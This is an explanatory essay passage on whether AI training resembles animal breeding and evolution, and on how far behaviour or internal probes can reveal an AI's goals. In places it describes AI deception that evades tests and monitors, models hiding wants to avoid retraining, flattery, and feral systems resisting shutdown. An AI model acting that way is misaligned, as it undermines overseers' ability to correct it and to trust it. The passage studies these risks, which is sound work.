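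*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, extends this to natural selection. The optimist suggests describing what selection favoured in more detail: finding mates, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease. Human wants then look much more like what selection "trained" for. That is a fair description in hindsight, but a forecaster has to choose the right description beforehand. Someone who expected humans to want copies of their genes would have done much worse than someone who expected them to want allies, although both had correctly described what selection favoured.

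Gradient descent has some advantages over breeding too. A breeder can work only with differences that already exist or arise by mutation, and the optimist doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English. A breeder's choices also carry little information. Picking one puppy out of eight is equivalent to making three yes-or-no decisions (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), and the puppy's genome contains a great deal that the breeder never considered. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate change for every parameter.

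But detailed feedback helps only if it is about the right thing. A developer can correct every word of a model's answer without learning why the model gave it.

### What a selector doesn't notice

Defenders of the evolution comparison reply that breeders, unlike AI developers, start from an animal they know. After a hundred generations of breeding, a dog still has a dog's appetites, fears and social habits. Even so, breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs got dogs that also struggle to breathe. A neural network starts from random numbers, so developers can take much less for granted.

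The tiger's coat shows how a trait can develop in an unexpected direction when nothing selects against it. Many of the animals that tigers hunt can't easily tell orange from green. Their eyesight in effect selected for tigers that were hard for them to see, and tigers ended up bright orange to human eyes, which a deer has no way to discover. Developers who reward what they can check may similarly end up with a model that looks right on every test but differs from what they wanted in a way they never thought to measure.

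Critics can reply, as they did to the lottery argument, that training favours some solutions, especially simple ones. They would still have to show that the simplest solution is the intended one.

The persona account gives critics a better answer. If post-training mostly chooses among human characters, developers start it with something partly familiar, as breeders do. Breeding may therefore be a good comparison for post-training, though a poor one for pretraining. The characters include liars and fanatics, so developers still have to select well. The comparison also weakens as reinforcement learning adds abilities that no human character had.

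Another defence is that critics have read too much into the evolution argument. On this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to show that the link between training and wants is complicated. Their pessimism depends on the further claims that some of the complications are hard to notice or fix, and that some appear only after an AI has thought about its goals or built other AIs. A developer's ability to run tests, look inside a network and change the rewards is then relevant to whether people can find and correct the complications, but it doesn't show that there won't be any.

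This makes the argument easier to defend, but evolution then supports only a small part of it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts a similarly modest version, that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Someone who expects disaster has to argue separately that developers won't find the important differences in time.

An AI that behaves well while it is weak enough to test safely might behave differently once it could do nearly anything. Developers could give it a little more power at a time, or try to convince it that it already has great power, but neither would be a reliable test. Promoting a clerk to head clerk wouldn't show how he would behave as emperor, and neither would telling him he was emperor when he could see that he wasn't. Breeding offers no guidance here, because no breeder has ever given animals that kind of power.

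### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for a single trait, tameness towards people. He bred from the foxes that showed the least fear and aggression, and his team did not train the cubs, so that any change would be inherited. Over the generations, more of the foxes wagged their tails at people, whined for attention and licked their keepers' hands.

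Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, although nobody had selected for these. Many biologists took this as evidence that tameness brings a set of other traits with it, which they call the domestication syndrome. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this interpretation. The foxes' ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes for decades, and some of these traits were present before Belyaev started.

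Their challenge does not undermine the main result. Belyaev could have predicted that his foxes would become tamer, because the first ones already differed in how they reacted to people and some of that difference was inherited. He had less reason to attribute the white patches to selection for tameness, because someone who had examined the founding animals could have predicted the patches without any theory of domestication.

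AI developers can make the same mistake if they look only at the finished model. A strange habit may come from post-training, or the pretrained network may already have had it. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by also running their coin-flip test on the pretrained network.

### Beetles, hens and the wrong measure

Belyaev chose individual foxes, but Wade selected whole populations of flour beetles in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976). Every 37 days he chose which populations would continue, favouring those with many adults in one part of the experiment and those with few in another. In a third part, the control, he did not select between populations.

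The selected populations responded within three or four generations, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200%. A population of 150 adults, for example, differs by 200% from a control of 50. The controls also fell, from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals within each population. Without the controls, he might have credited the whole decline in the small populations to his own choices.

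The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* uses this kind of experiment as a warning. Someone selecting for small populations might hope for beetles that lay fewer eggs, and get beetles that eat the young. In Wade's summary of his results, changed rates of cannibalism were only part of the reason the populations differed in size. His experiment is good evidence that selecting for a number such as population size can change behaviour in ways you can't see from the number. It is weaker evidence for the popular version, in which the beetles simply ate the young instead of laying fewer eggs.

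A breeder who knew flour beetles well could have listed cannibalism among the likely results. According to *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, a review, early studies traced changes over generations to differences in productivity and cannibalism. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) studied a related species in which beetles of some inbred strains are much more cannibalistic than those of others. The strains had kept this difference for over two decades without further selection, and cannibalism greatly affects the species' population size. So the breeder could have known that cannibalism varies, that beetles inherit it and that it changes population size, the number she is selecting for, but she could not have worked any of this out from that number alone.

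In the pessimist's other example, farmers who breed from the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared cage can end up with aggressive hens that make their neighbours lay less. Suppose a cage holds nine calm hens that each lay 5 eggs a week, for a total of 45. A bully lays 6 but makes every other hen lay half an egg less. If one of the nine is a bully, the cage produces 6 + 8 × 4.5 = 42 eggs. The bully is the best layer, so the farmer breeds from her. Once all nine are bullies, each lays 6 − 8 × 0.5 = 2 eggs, and the cage produces 18.

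The farmer could have avoided this by comparing whole cages, since the calm cage would have won. The optimist concludes that such surprises happen to breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for, and that careful developers can do better. That is right about the hens, where a few minutes of arithmetic is enough to find the problem, but it's less reassuring about the beetles, where a breeder would also have needed to know which behaviours could change.

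A developer who rewards whichever answer users like best is in a similar position to the farmer. Users like correct answers, and many also like flattery. A developer who thinks about this in advance can predict that the model will learn to flatter, but will find it harder to predict habits that earn reward in ways nobody has thought of.

### Selection among AI systems

So far the comparison has been with the training of one system. There is also selection between finished systems, because companies copy and improve the ones that succeed and abandon the rest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this will favour selfish AI whatever individual developers intend. He relies on three conditions set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection to occur:

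1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes or even living things. Web browsers meet them, and so do AI systems, because companies build different models, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells.

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents a goal and a rule. Some agents have to obey the law, while others only have to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second kind have slightly more options, so they make more money and other companies copy them. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. By this definition, a chatbot would be selfish if it charmed its users so much that they protested when the company tried to retire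 it.

He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait. If copies are exact, it says:

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is the trait, w is how many copies each system leaves, and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half the systems obey the law (z = 0) and half only avoid getting caught (z = 1). If each system in the second group leaves 1.1 copies on average and each in the first leaves 1, the covariance is 0.025 and the average of w is 1.05, so the second group's share rises from 50% to about 52.4%. After 25 such rounds it reaches about 92%.

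Now suppose that customers, courts and inspectors punish rule-breaking enough that agents that break rules leave only 0.9 copies for every copy left by agents that don't. After 25 rounds, the rule-breakers' share falls to about 7%. The equation is the same and Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can infer from those conditions that some trait will spread, but not which one.

Boudry and Friederich make this objection in more detail in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and often kill or refuse to breed from a dog that attacks someone. So selection under these conditions can favour the opposite of selfishness. They think Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in this broad sense, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which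 nobody does the choosing.

To separate the cases, Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, including how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how gradual the changes are and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Bacteria in a dish are close to the standard case. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves but don't vary. AI development differs from the standard case because companies borrow ideas from competitors' products, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. Engineers also make large changes at once and can partly predict the effects. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference.

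They therefore call today's AI domesticated, meaning that people control its reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. "Domesticated" doesn't mean safe, because the result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Hendrycks anticipates this reply and doesn't think the distinction between natural and artificial selection is useful here. A company that would prefer a safer model may still release the more profitable one, because otherwise a competitor will. In his view, this kind of pressure mostly determines what people choose. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also favour safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the industry. They grant that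 AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aeroplane and its makers understand it less well.

The aviation example works because a crash is obvious to everyone. Customers and regulators can't punish a fault they don't notice, and some of the traits Hendrycks fears, such as deception, are hard to notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems are deceptive, 50 clumsily and 50 skilfully, and a test catches 90% of the clumsy deceivers and 10% of the skilful ones. It removes 45 clumsy deceivers and 5 skilful ones. If it rejects no honest systems, the deceptive share falls from 10% to about 5%, but 45 of the remaining 50 deceivers are skilful.

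Boudry and Friederich object that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection will create selfish systems from nothing, but it doesn't work if training has already produced a few by accident, or if the pretrained network learned the behaviour from human writing. Similarly, some of the hens were slightly more aggressive to begin with, and the farmer's measure favoured them without any scheming on their part.

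The two sides agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control, they would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of competition among these systems would produce ones that fight to survive and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case the process would still not be blind. That should reassure us only if the systems doing the planning wanted what we want.

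### Which parts of the comparison carry weight

Mutations are random and evolution takes thousands of years, but these differences from training matter little, because even a careful breeder or a fast computer can select for the wrong thing.

The most important feature is that every selector, whether a deer, a farmer or a developer, acts only on what it can detect. We don't need evolution to establish this. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues from networks alone that you can know a network has a low loss without knowing how it achieves it, so you can't say much about what it will do in new situations until you study it further. Evolution is a vivid example, but we can't use it to predict how far an AI's wants will be from what its developers intended, because natural selection worked through genomes, with sparse feedback and no foresight, and developers have better tools.

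If training is like breeding, we can make some hopeful predictions. When a trait is visible, already present in the stock and steadily selected for, we should expect to get more of it, at least in conditions like those under which it was selected. Politeness in an assistant meets all of these requirements. But developers who want a system that would still defer to people after becoming more powerful than them can't observe that trait directly or reproduce those conditions.

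Where direct evidence exists, it should count for more than either comparison. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with wars. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next war's toll. But it would be absurd to estimate the toll of a war already under way from that figure when people could count the casualties. Today's AI systems are like the war under way, because researchers can examine them. A system much more capable than any we have is still like the next war, so we need both the comparisons and whatever we can learn from present systems.

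## How much behaviour can reveal about a mind's goals

Several mathematical results show that even unlimited observation of a mind's behaviour can fail to determine its goals, unless we also assume something about how it thinks or can look inside it. So watching alone may not tell us what an AI system wants, even though researchers can watch one for longer, and in more situations, than anyone has ever watched an octopus.

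### Predicting by attributing wants

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, we predict from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, the way a cook knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. With the design stance, we assume the thing will work as designed, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

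In one of Dennett's examples, a woman learns by phone that someone is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics and nothing else would have to calculate every turn and near-collision of the drive to make the same prediction.

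The intentional stance also works on most mammals, fish, chess programs and, a little, on clams. It often can't predict a chess player's exact move, but it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. One objection is that the stance works on everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing a desire to it doesn't help us predict anything.

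He thinks that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that this strategy reliably predicts. He admits that two very different sets of beliefs and desires could predict someone's behaviour equally well, but thinks this possibility is negligible in practice for humans, because we are connected to the world in so many ways. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank instead if someone rewired it. If it could also see people shivering, work out that it was in Winnipeg in December and shop around for fuel, it would be hard to interpret as controlling anything except a room's temperature.

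Today's AI systems also have many connections to the world, which gives some hope that their behaviour can reveal their goals. But the intentional stance starts by attributing to a thing the desires it ought to have. For people, Dennett lists survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and we could write a similar list for a bear. We can make these lists because we know what kinds of creature people and bears are. An AI presumably ought to have the desires its makers intended, but whether it has them is the question in dispute.

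### One record of behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, were interested in how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but their reasoning applies to any agent. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns those values into behaviour, π:

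p(R) = π

The planner p includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the agent's policy π and has to infer both p and the reward function R from it. Many pairs of p and R produce the same π, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to 12.

Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her office every morning and never the lift. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of the stairs | Value of the lift | How she chooses | What she does |
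|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always picks the higher value | Takes the stairs |
| −1 | 0 | Always picks the lower value | Takes the stairs |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs from fixed habit, whatever the values | Takes the stairs |

In the first row she is rational and likes the stairs. In the second she dislikes them and is perfectly irrational, always doing the opposite of what would suit her. In the third she doesn't want anything. Watching her on more mornings or in other buildings wouldn't help, because we can extend each explanation to cover whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goal fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner.

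Looking for the simplest explanation, as most people would, gives little reason to reject the second one, even if it seems silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. All three are also close to the simplest possible, because they add very little to a plain description of what she does.

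The true explanation is probably longer. Perhaps she wants to be fit, overestimates how much the stairs help, and dislikes waiting. To separate her wants from her mistakes, the explanation has to specify how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such details, so a preference for simplicity may favour the wrong explanations. They argue for this last step but don't prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language.

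All the explanations predict that she will take the stairs, but someone who wants to help her needs to know which one is right. An office on a high floor would help her if the first is right, and a ban on stairs would help if the second is. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict an agent that never changes, and who already knows what it does in every situation.

The difference between lacking skill and having a different goal also matters if the agent is going to become more capable. Suppose a chess player keeps losing his queen early. Lessons will correct this if he is trying to win and plays badly, but they will help him lose faster if he secretly wants to lose. AI developers regularly make their systems more capable, so when a model leaves a fault in a program, they need to know whether it failed to find the fault or didn't care about it.

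People can judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. For example, we assume that someone who burns her hand didn't want to. It is much less clear which normative assumptions hold for an AI.

### Different goals in a perfectly rational agent

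Even if we know an agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour may not reveal its goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains when an observer has unlimited data. AI researchers call a goal identifiable if the data could single it out and partially identifiable if the data only narrow it down.

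One source of ambiguity is a change to the rewards known as potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. Φ attaches any number we like to each state, and γ is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. For an agent that can be in a kitchen or a garden, let γ be ½, Φ(kitchen) be 0 and Φ(garden) be 2:

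| Step | Value under the first goal | Value under the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Goes from the kitchen to the garden | 1 | 2 |
| Stays in the garden | 1 | 0 |
| Goes from the garden to the kitchen | 0 | −2 |

An agent with the first goal values being in the garden, while an agent with the second values arriving and dislikes leaving but is indifferent to being there. Both go to the garden and stay. Under the first goal, staying is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and leaving and coming straight back is worth 1. Under the second, staying is worth 0. Leaving is worth −2 and arriving is worth 2, which is halved because it happens a step later, so leaving and coming straight back is worth −2 + ½ × 2 = −1. Staying is better by 1 in both cases, so even an agent that makes more mistakes when less is at stake would make the same mistakes under either goal.

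This ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict the agent, because the extra terms cancel out over time. The two agents would still behave alike if someone rearranged the doors, provided they valued the future in the same way.

A second kind of ambiguity is more dangerous. Suppose two agents live in a building with a red room and a blue room. In each room they can wait, which both value at 4, or press a button that is equally likely to take them to the red room or the blue room. The first agent values a press at 10 if it leads to red and 0 if it leads to blue. The second has these values the other way round. A press is worth 5 on average to both, so both always press, and we could not tell them apart even after years of watching. But if we put them in a building where the button always leads to the red room, the first agent will keep pressing and the second will wait.

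Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has even slightly different results in a new environment, an observer who learned the agent's goal from its behaviour in the old environment may have learned nothing about how much the agent values that action. The proof assumes that the agent's rewards can depend on where an action leads, as in the example.

### Known goals, unknown beliefs

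What an agent does also depends on what it believes. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this helps us guess how bears might behave as the climate changes. But an observer who has seen only winters that were both cold and dark can't tell which of the two the bear is responding to. Each possibility leads to a different prediction for a warm winter, although the bear wants the same thing in both cases.

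Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied this problem for AI. Unlike the earlier results, they give the observer the big advantage of knowing the AI's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. The observer doesn't know the AI's world model, its internal account of what causes what. They describe this model as a set of equations, without claiming that the AI literally contains any.

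They assume that the AI always chooses whatever its world model predicts will give the highest expected utility. They also assume that it is grounded, which means that in the setting where people have observed it, its beliefs about the results of each decision are correct:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for everything people measured, P_d for the real probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the AI's beliefs about them. The AI is weakly predictable in a new situation if we can rule out at least one of its possible decisions there, whichever world model it has, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

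Their first theorem covers situations in which something outside the AI's control fixes a variable Z at a value z. Utility Y lies between 0 and 1. If the AI has no other information about the case, we can rule out decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which:

E_d[Y | z]·P_d(z) − (E_d*[Y | z]·P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0

E_d[Y | z] is the average utility after decision d in cases where Z equalled z. From the data, we know how the decisions turned out in those cases, but not what the AI thinks would have happened in the other cases if Z had been z. We therefore assume that in the other cases d would always have failed and d* would always have succeeded. If d still does better than d*, no world model that fits the data could make the AI prefer d*.

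When the AI also knows some facts c about the case, such as a patient's age, the condition becomes:

u₁q₁ / (q₁ + m₁) − (u₂q₂ + m₂) / (q₂ + m₂) > 0

For decision d, q₁ is the share of cases that had both c and z, u₁ is the average utility in those cases, and m₁ is the share of cases in which Z was not z. q₂, u₂ and m₂ are the same quantities for decision d*.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and wants patients to get better. A patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the result. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. People then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. The table gives the results under two world models, A and B:

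| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | Gets better normally, with treatment 0 / 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, model A, treatment 0 / 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, model B, treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| 2 | 0 | No / yes | No / no | Yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | No / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
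| Expected utility | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit everything people have observed, and an AI with either model normally chooses treatment 1. If blood pressure is fixed at 1, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, because it expects a utility of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0. An AI with model B switches to treatment 0, because it expects 0.8 from treatment 0 and 0.4 from treatment 1. The models differ only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in the data.

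The theorem gives the same answer. Among patients who received treatment 1, 40% had a blood pressure of 1 and got better, compared with 20% of those who received treatment 0. The formula gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for ruling out treatment 0 and 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8 for ruling out treatment 1. Neither is above zero, so we can't rule out either treatment.

Prediction is easier when the new situation was already common in the data. Suppose 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and the two figures were 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. The formula would then give 0.8 − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5, so we could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0.

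In practice an AI may want something slightly different from what people measure. The medical AI might pursue its own idea of health. If at least 90% of the patients who are well by the doctors' measure are also well by the AI's, the first result falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we don't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the doctors' measure, the result falls to −1, and we can infer nothing from the AI's past behaviour about what it will choose. Bellot and colleagues find the same when the AI knows that some variable will behave differently but nobody knows how.

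These results cover every world model that fits the data, including biologically implausible ones. Someone who knows how the second drug works could reject many of them, and Bellot and colleagues show that even modest knowledge of what causes what narrows the range. So the theorem limits what we can conclude with certainty from behaviour, but a reasonable forecast may still be much better than a guess. The example is still worrying for anyone who hopes that giving an AI the right goal would make it predictable, because this AI has the right goal and we don't know which treatment it will choose.

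### Assumptions and varied settings

An observer can make prediction possible again by assuming more about how the agent chooses. Economists and AI researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This lets an observer learn from mistakes as well as successes. The inference goes wrong when mistakes are systematic, because the observer will take them for something the agent wants.

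It is fairly safe to assume that a capable AI system has some rationality. A system that repairs faults in thousands of unfamiliar programs is unlikely to be acting from fixed habit, and nobody seriously believes that it wants the programs to fail but is very bad at making that happen. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that this rationality is an assumption, but scientists routinely make assumptions like it. The assumption is less safe for behaviour that we have seen only a few times.

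Observers can also vary the situation. In the example of the two rooms, a single day in the second building would reveal which room the agent prefers. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that comes from watching in too few places. The first kind is superficial. For instance, doubling all of an agent's values doesn't change its choices. Experimenters can remove the second kind by watching the agent in a fairly small number of well-chosen environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough if they differ in the right way.

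Both results depend on knowing how the agent turns its goals into choices. When we don't know this, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, and observing the agent in more environments can't solve it. The experimenter also has to create the environments that matter, and nobody can safely create one in which an AI really could overpower everybody.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the usual proofs also assume that the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models. In their own experiment, they gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger maps and on maps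 with more walls, but turning or mirroring the maps made no significant difference. Even in this simple task, someone who saw only the mistakes might conclude that the model didn't much want to reach the goal, when the map was too hard for it.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. On other maps, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

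Wanting keys is only one possible explanation for the model's behaviour. The instructions explained what keys and doors were, so the model may have inferred that a key would be useful. It may also have learned from human writing that characters in games pick up keys. These explanations lead to different predictions, which an experimenter could test by calling the key a stone or by telling the model that the key is useless. Arghal and colleagues instead looked inside the model.

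### Reading goals from the inside

An AI's internals are far easier to study than an animal's brain, because researchers can record the activity of every part of a network and change any part. In the kitchen, office and hospital examples, several combinations of goals and beliefs led to the same behaviour. If researchers could read either the goals or the beliefs directly, they would have much less to infer.

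Arghal and colleagues used probes, small programs trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Their probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, which helps to separate wants from beliefs. If a model walks the wrong way but its internal map puts the goal in that direction, it is mistaken about where the goal is and may still be trying to reach it. Before the model reasoned, its activity contained more about the layout and the longer plan, and afterwards it was mostly about the next move.

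A probe can show that some information is present without showing that the network uses it. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the network's activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes too, as when they made an assistant sarcastic by switching on a pattern. Earlier researchers studied a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. It had developed an internal picture of the board, and changing this picture changed its predictions.

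But Arghal and colleagues knew what the goal was, because they had assigned it. To train a probe, researchers need examples labelled with the right answers. Anyone looking for a goal that nobody intended has no such examples and may not know what to look for.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this problem in detail in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want a detector that warns people when a model is strategically deceptive, meaning that it tries to give someone a false belief in order to get something. To test a detector, researchers need cases that they know to be deceptive or honest, but to identify those cases they must already know what the model believes and wants.

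Animals illustrate the difficulty. A stick insect fools birds with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs to relieve itself, then plays in the garden, might be trying to mislead its owner or might only have learned that whining opens doors. We could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably acting from habit, whereas a poker player will stop bluffing if he thinks his opponent can see through it.

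Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to hide its favouritism, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that only further investigation could settle the question. If the model were planning, we might expect it to write differently after learning that nobody was monitoring it.

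In many experiments, researchers avoid the problem by telling a model to play a deceptive character. This makes it unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or only following instructions, and a detector that recognises this kind of acting might miss real deception. A story can also change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest in context. Smith and colleagues accept the reasoning a model writes before it answers as a sound way to label examples from today's models, but they doubt that this will be a complete solution in future.

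So far, researchers can read some of a model's beliefs and plans, mostly in small tasks where they know what to look for. Arghal and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Methods for reading a model's internals could improve quickly, and no theorem limits them in the way that theorems limit what we can infer from behaviour alone. But researchers will still have to decide which internal pattern counts as a goal, and they will probably do so partly by checking which pattern best predicts behaviour.

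### How scientists ask animals what they want

Animal welfare scientists also have to find out what a mind wants without a reliable report from it. Their simplest method is to offer an animal a choice. In the 1960s a British government committee advised against fine wire mesh for the floors of hens' cages, presumably imagining how it would feel to stand on. When B. O. Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose between floors in 1973, the hens preferred the fine mesh.

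An animal's choices can mislead us about what it wants. When Marian Dawkins offered hens a cage or an outdoor run, those that had always lived in cages chose the cage at first but soon came to prefer the run. A choice also shows only which option an animal prefers, and it may care very little about either. To find out how much it cares, experimenters make it work for what it wants. In 2001 Georgia Mason and colleagues gave farmed mink access to extra nest sites, toys, a pool of water and other things through weighted doors, then made the doors heavier. The mink put most effort into reaching the pool. When the researchers locked them out of it, the animals' levels of a stress hormone rose, much as they did when the mink went without food.

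Economists have a measure for this, the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in the amount obtained / percentage change in the price

Suppose a hen earns 100 portions of food a day when each portion takes 10 pecks at a key, and 95 portions when it takes 20. The pecks required have risen by 100% and the amount earned has fallen by 5%, so the elasticity is −0.05. If visits to a dust bath fall from 100 to 40 after the same rise in pecks, the elasticity is −0.6. Experimenters can therefore tell that the hen gives up dust baths much more readily than food, without knowing what either feels like to her.

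Researchers have begun to give language models similar choices, and they have some advantages over people who study hens. They can erase a model's memory of one test before the next, repeat a test thousands of times, and change one word while keeping everything else the same. But tests on animals rely on assumptions that are much less safe to make about a language model.

The mink got tired and had limited time, so pushing a heavy door used up something they needed. A model doesn't get tired from writing a thousand extra words to get what it has chosen, and we have no reason to assume that it minds. An experimenter would first have to find something the model does care about losing, such as success at its task, which requires already knowing one of its wants. The hens also stood on real wire, whereas a model usually chooses between descriptions and nothing happens afterwards, so we may learn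 only which description it is more likely to name.

A model's ability to report its wants doesn't solve the problem either. Dennett points out that language makes even people sound more definite than they are. A man who orders baked beans may name a number if the waiter asks how many, although he never had one in mind. A model will answer nearly any question of this kind, and it has read how millions of people answered similar ones. A hen's choices can't come from reading about what hens like, but a model that avoids options it associates with pain may have an aversion of its own or may be imitating people who do.

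Perhaps the most serious difference is that a model, unlike a hen, may recognise that it is being tested and guess what the experimenter hopes to find, because it has read about similar tests. It might then choose what a good assistant would choose, or hide a want that would lead its developers to retrain it. Repeating the test thousands of times won't help if the model recognises it every time.

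Experimenters can avoid some of these problems. They can offer options that no person has written about, such as invented symbols that lead to different tasks, so that a model can't just copy human preferences. They can make the choice a small part of a long, ordinary task, where the model is less likely to suspect a test, and then act on whatever it chooses. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test, just as Mason's team measured a hormone as well as watching the doors.

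## What trained AI systems have turned out to want

Someone who trains an AI system knows what she rewarded, which someone studying an animal usually doesn't. She can predict what the training will make the system want, train it, and then test it in a new situation. Many such experiments have been run. Few researchers recorded their predictions first, but we can still ask whether anyone expected the result, and whether a careful observer could have.

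### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The levels varied, so the networks couldn't memorise them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the networks still got past the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

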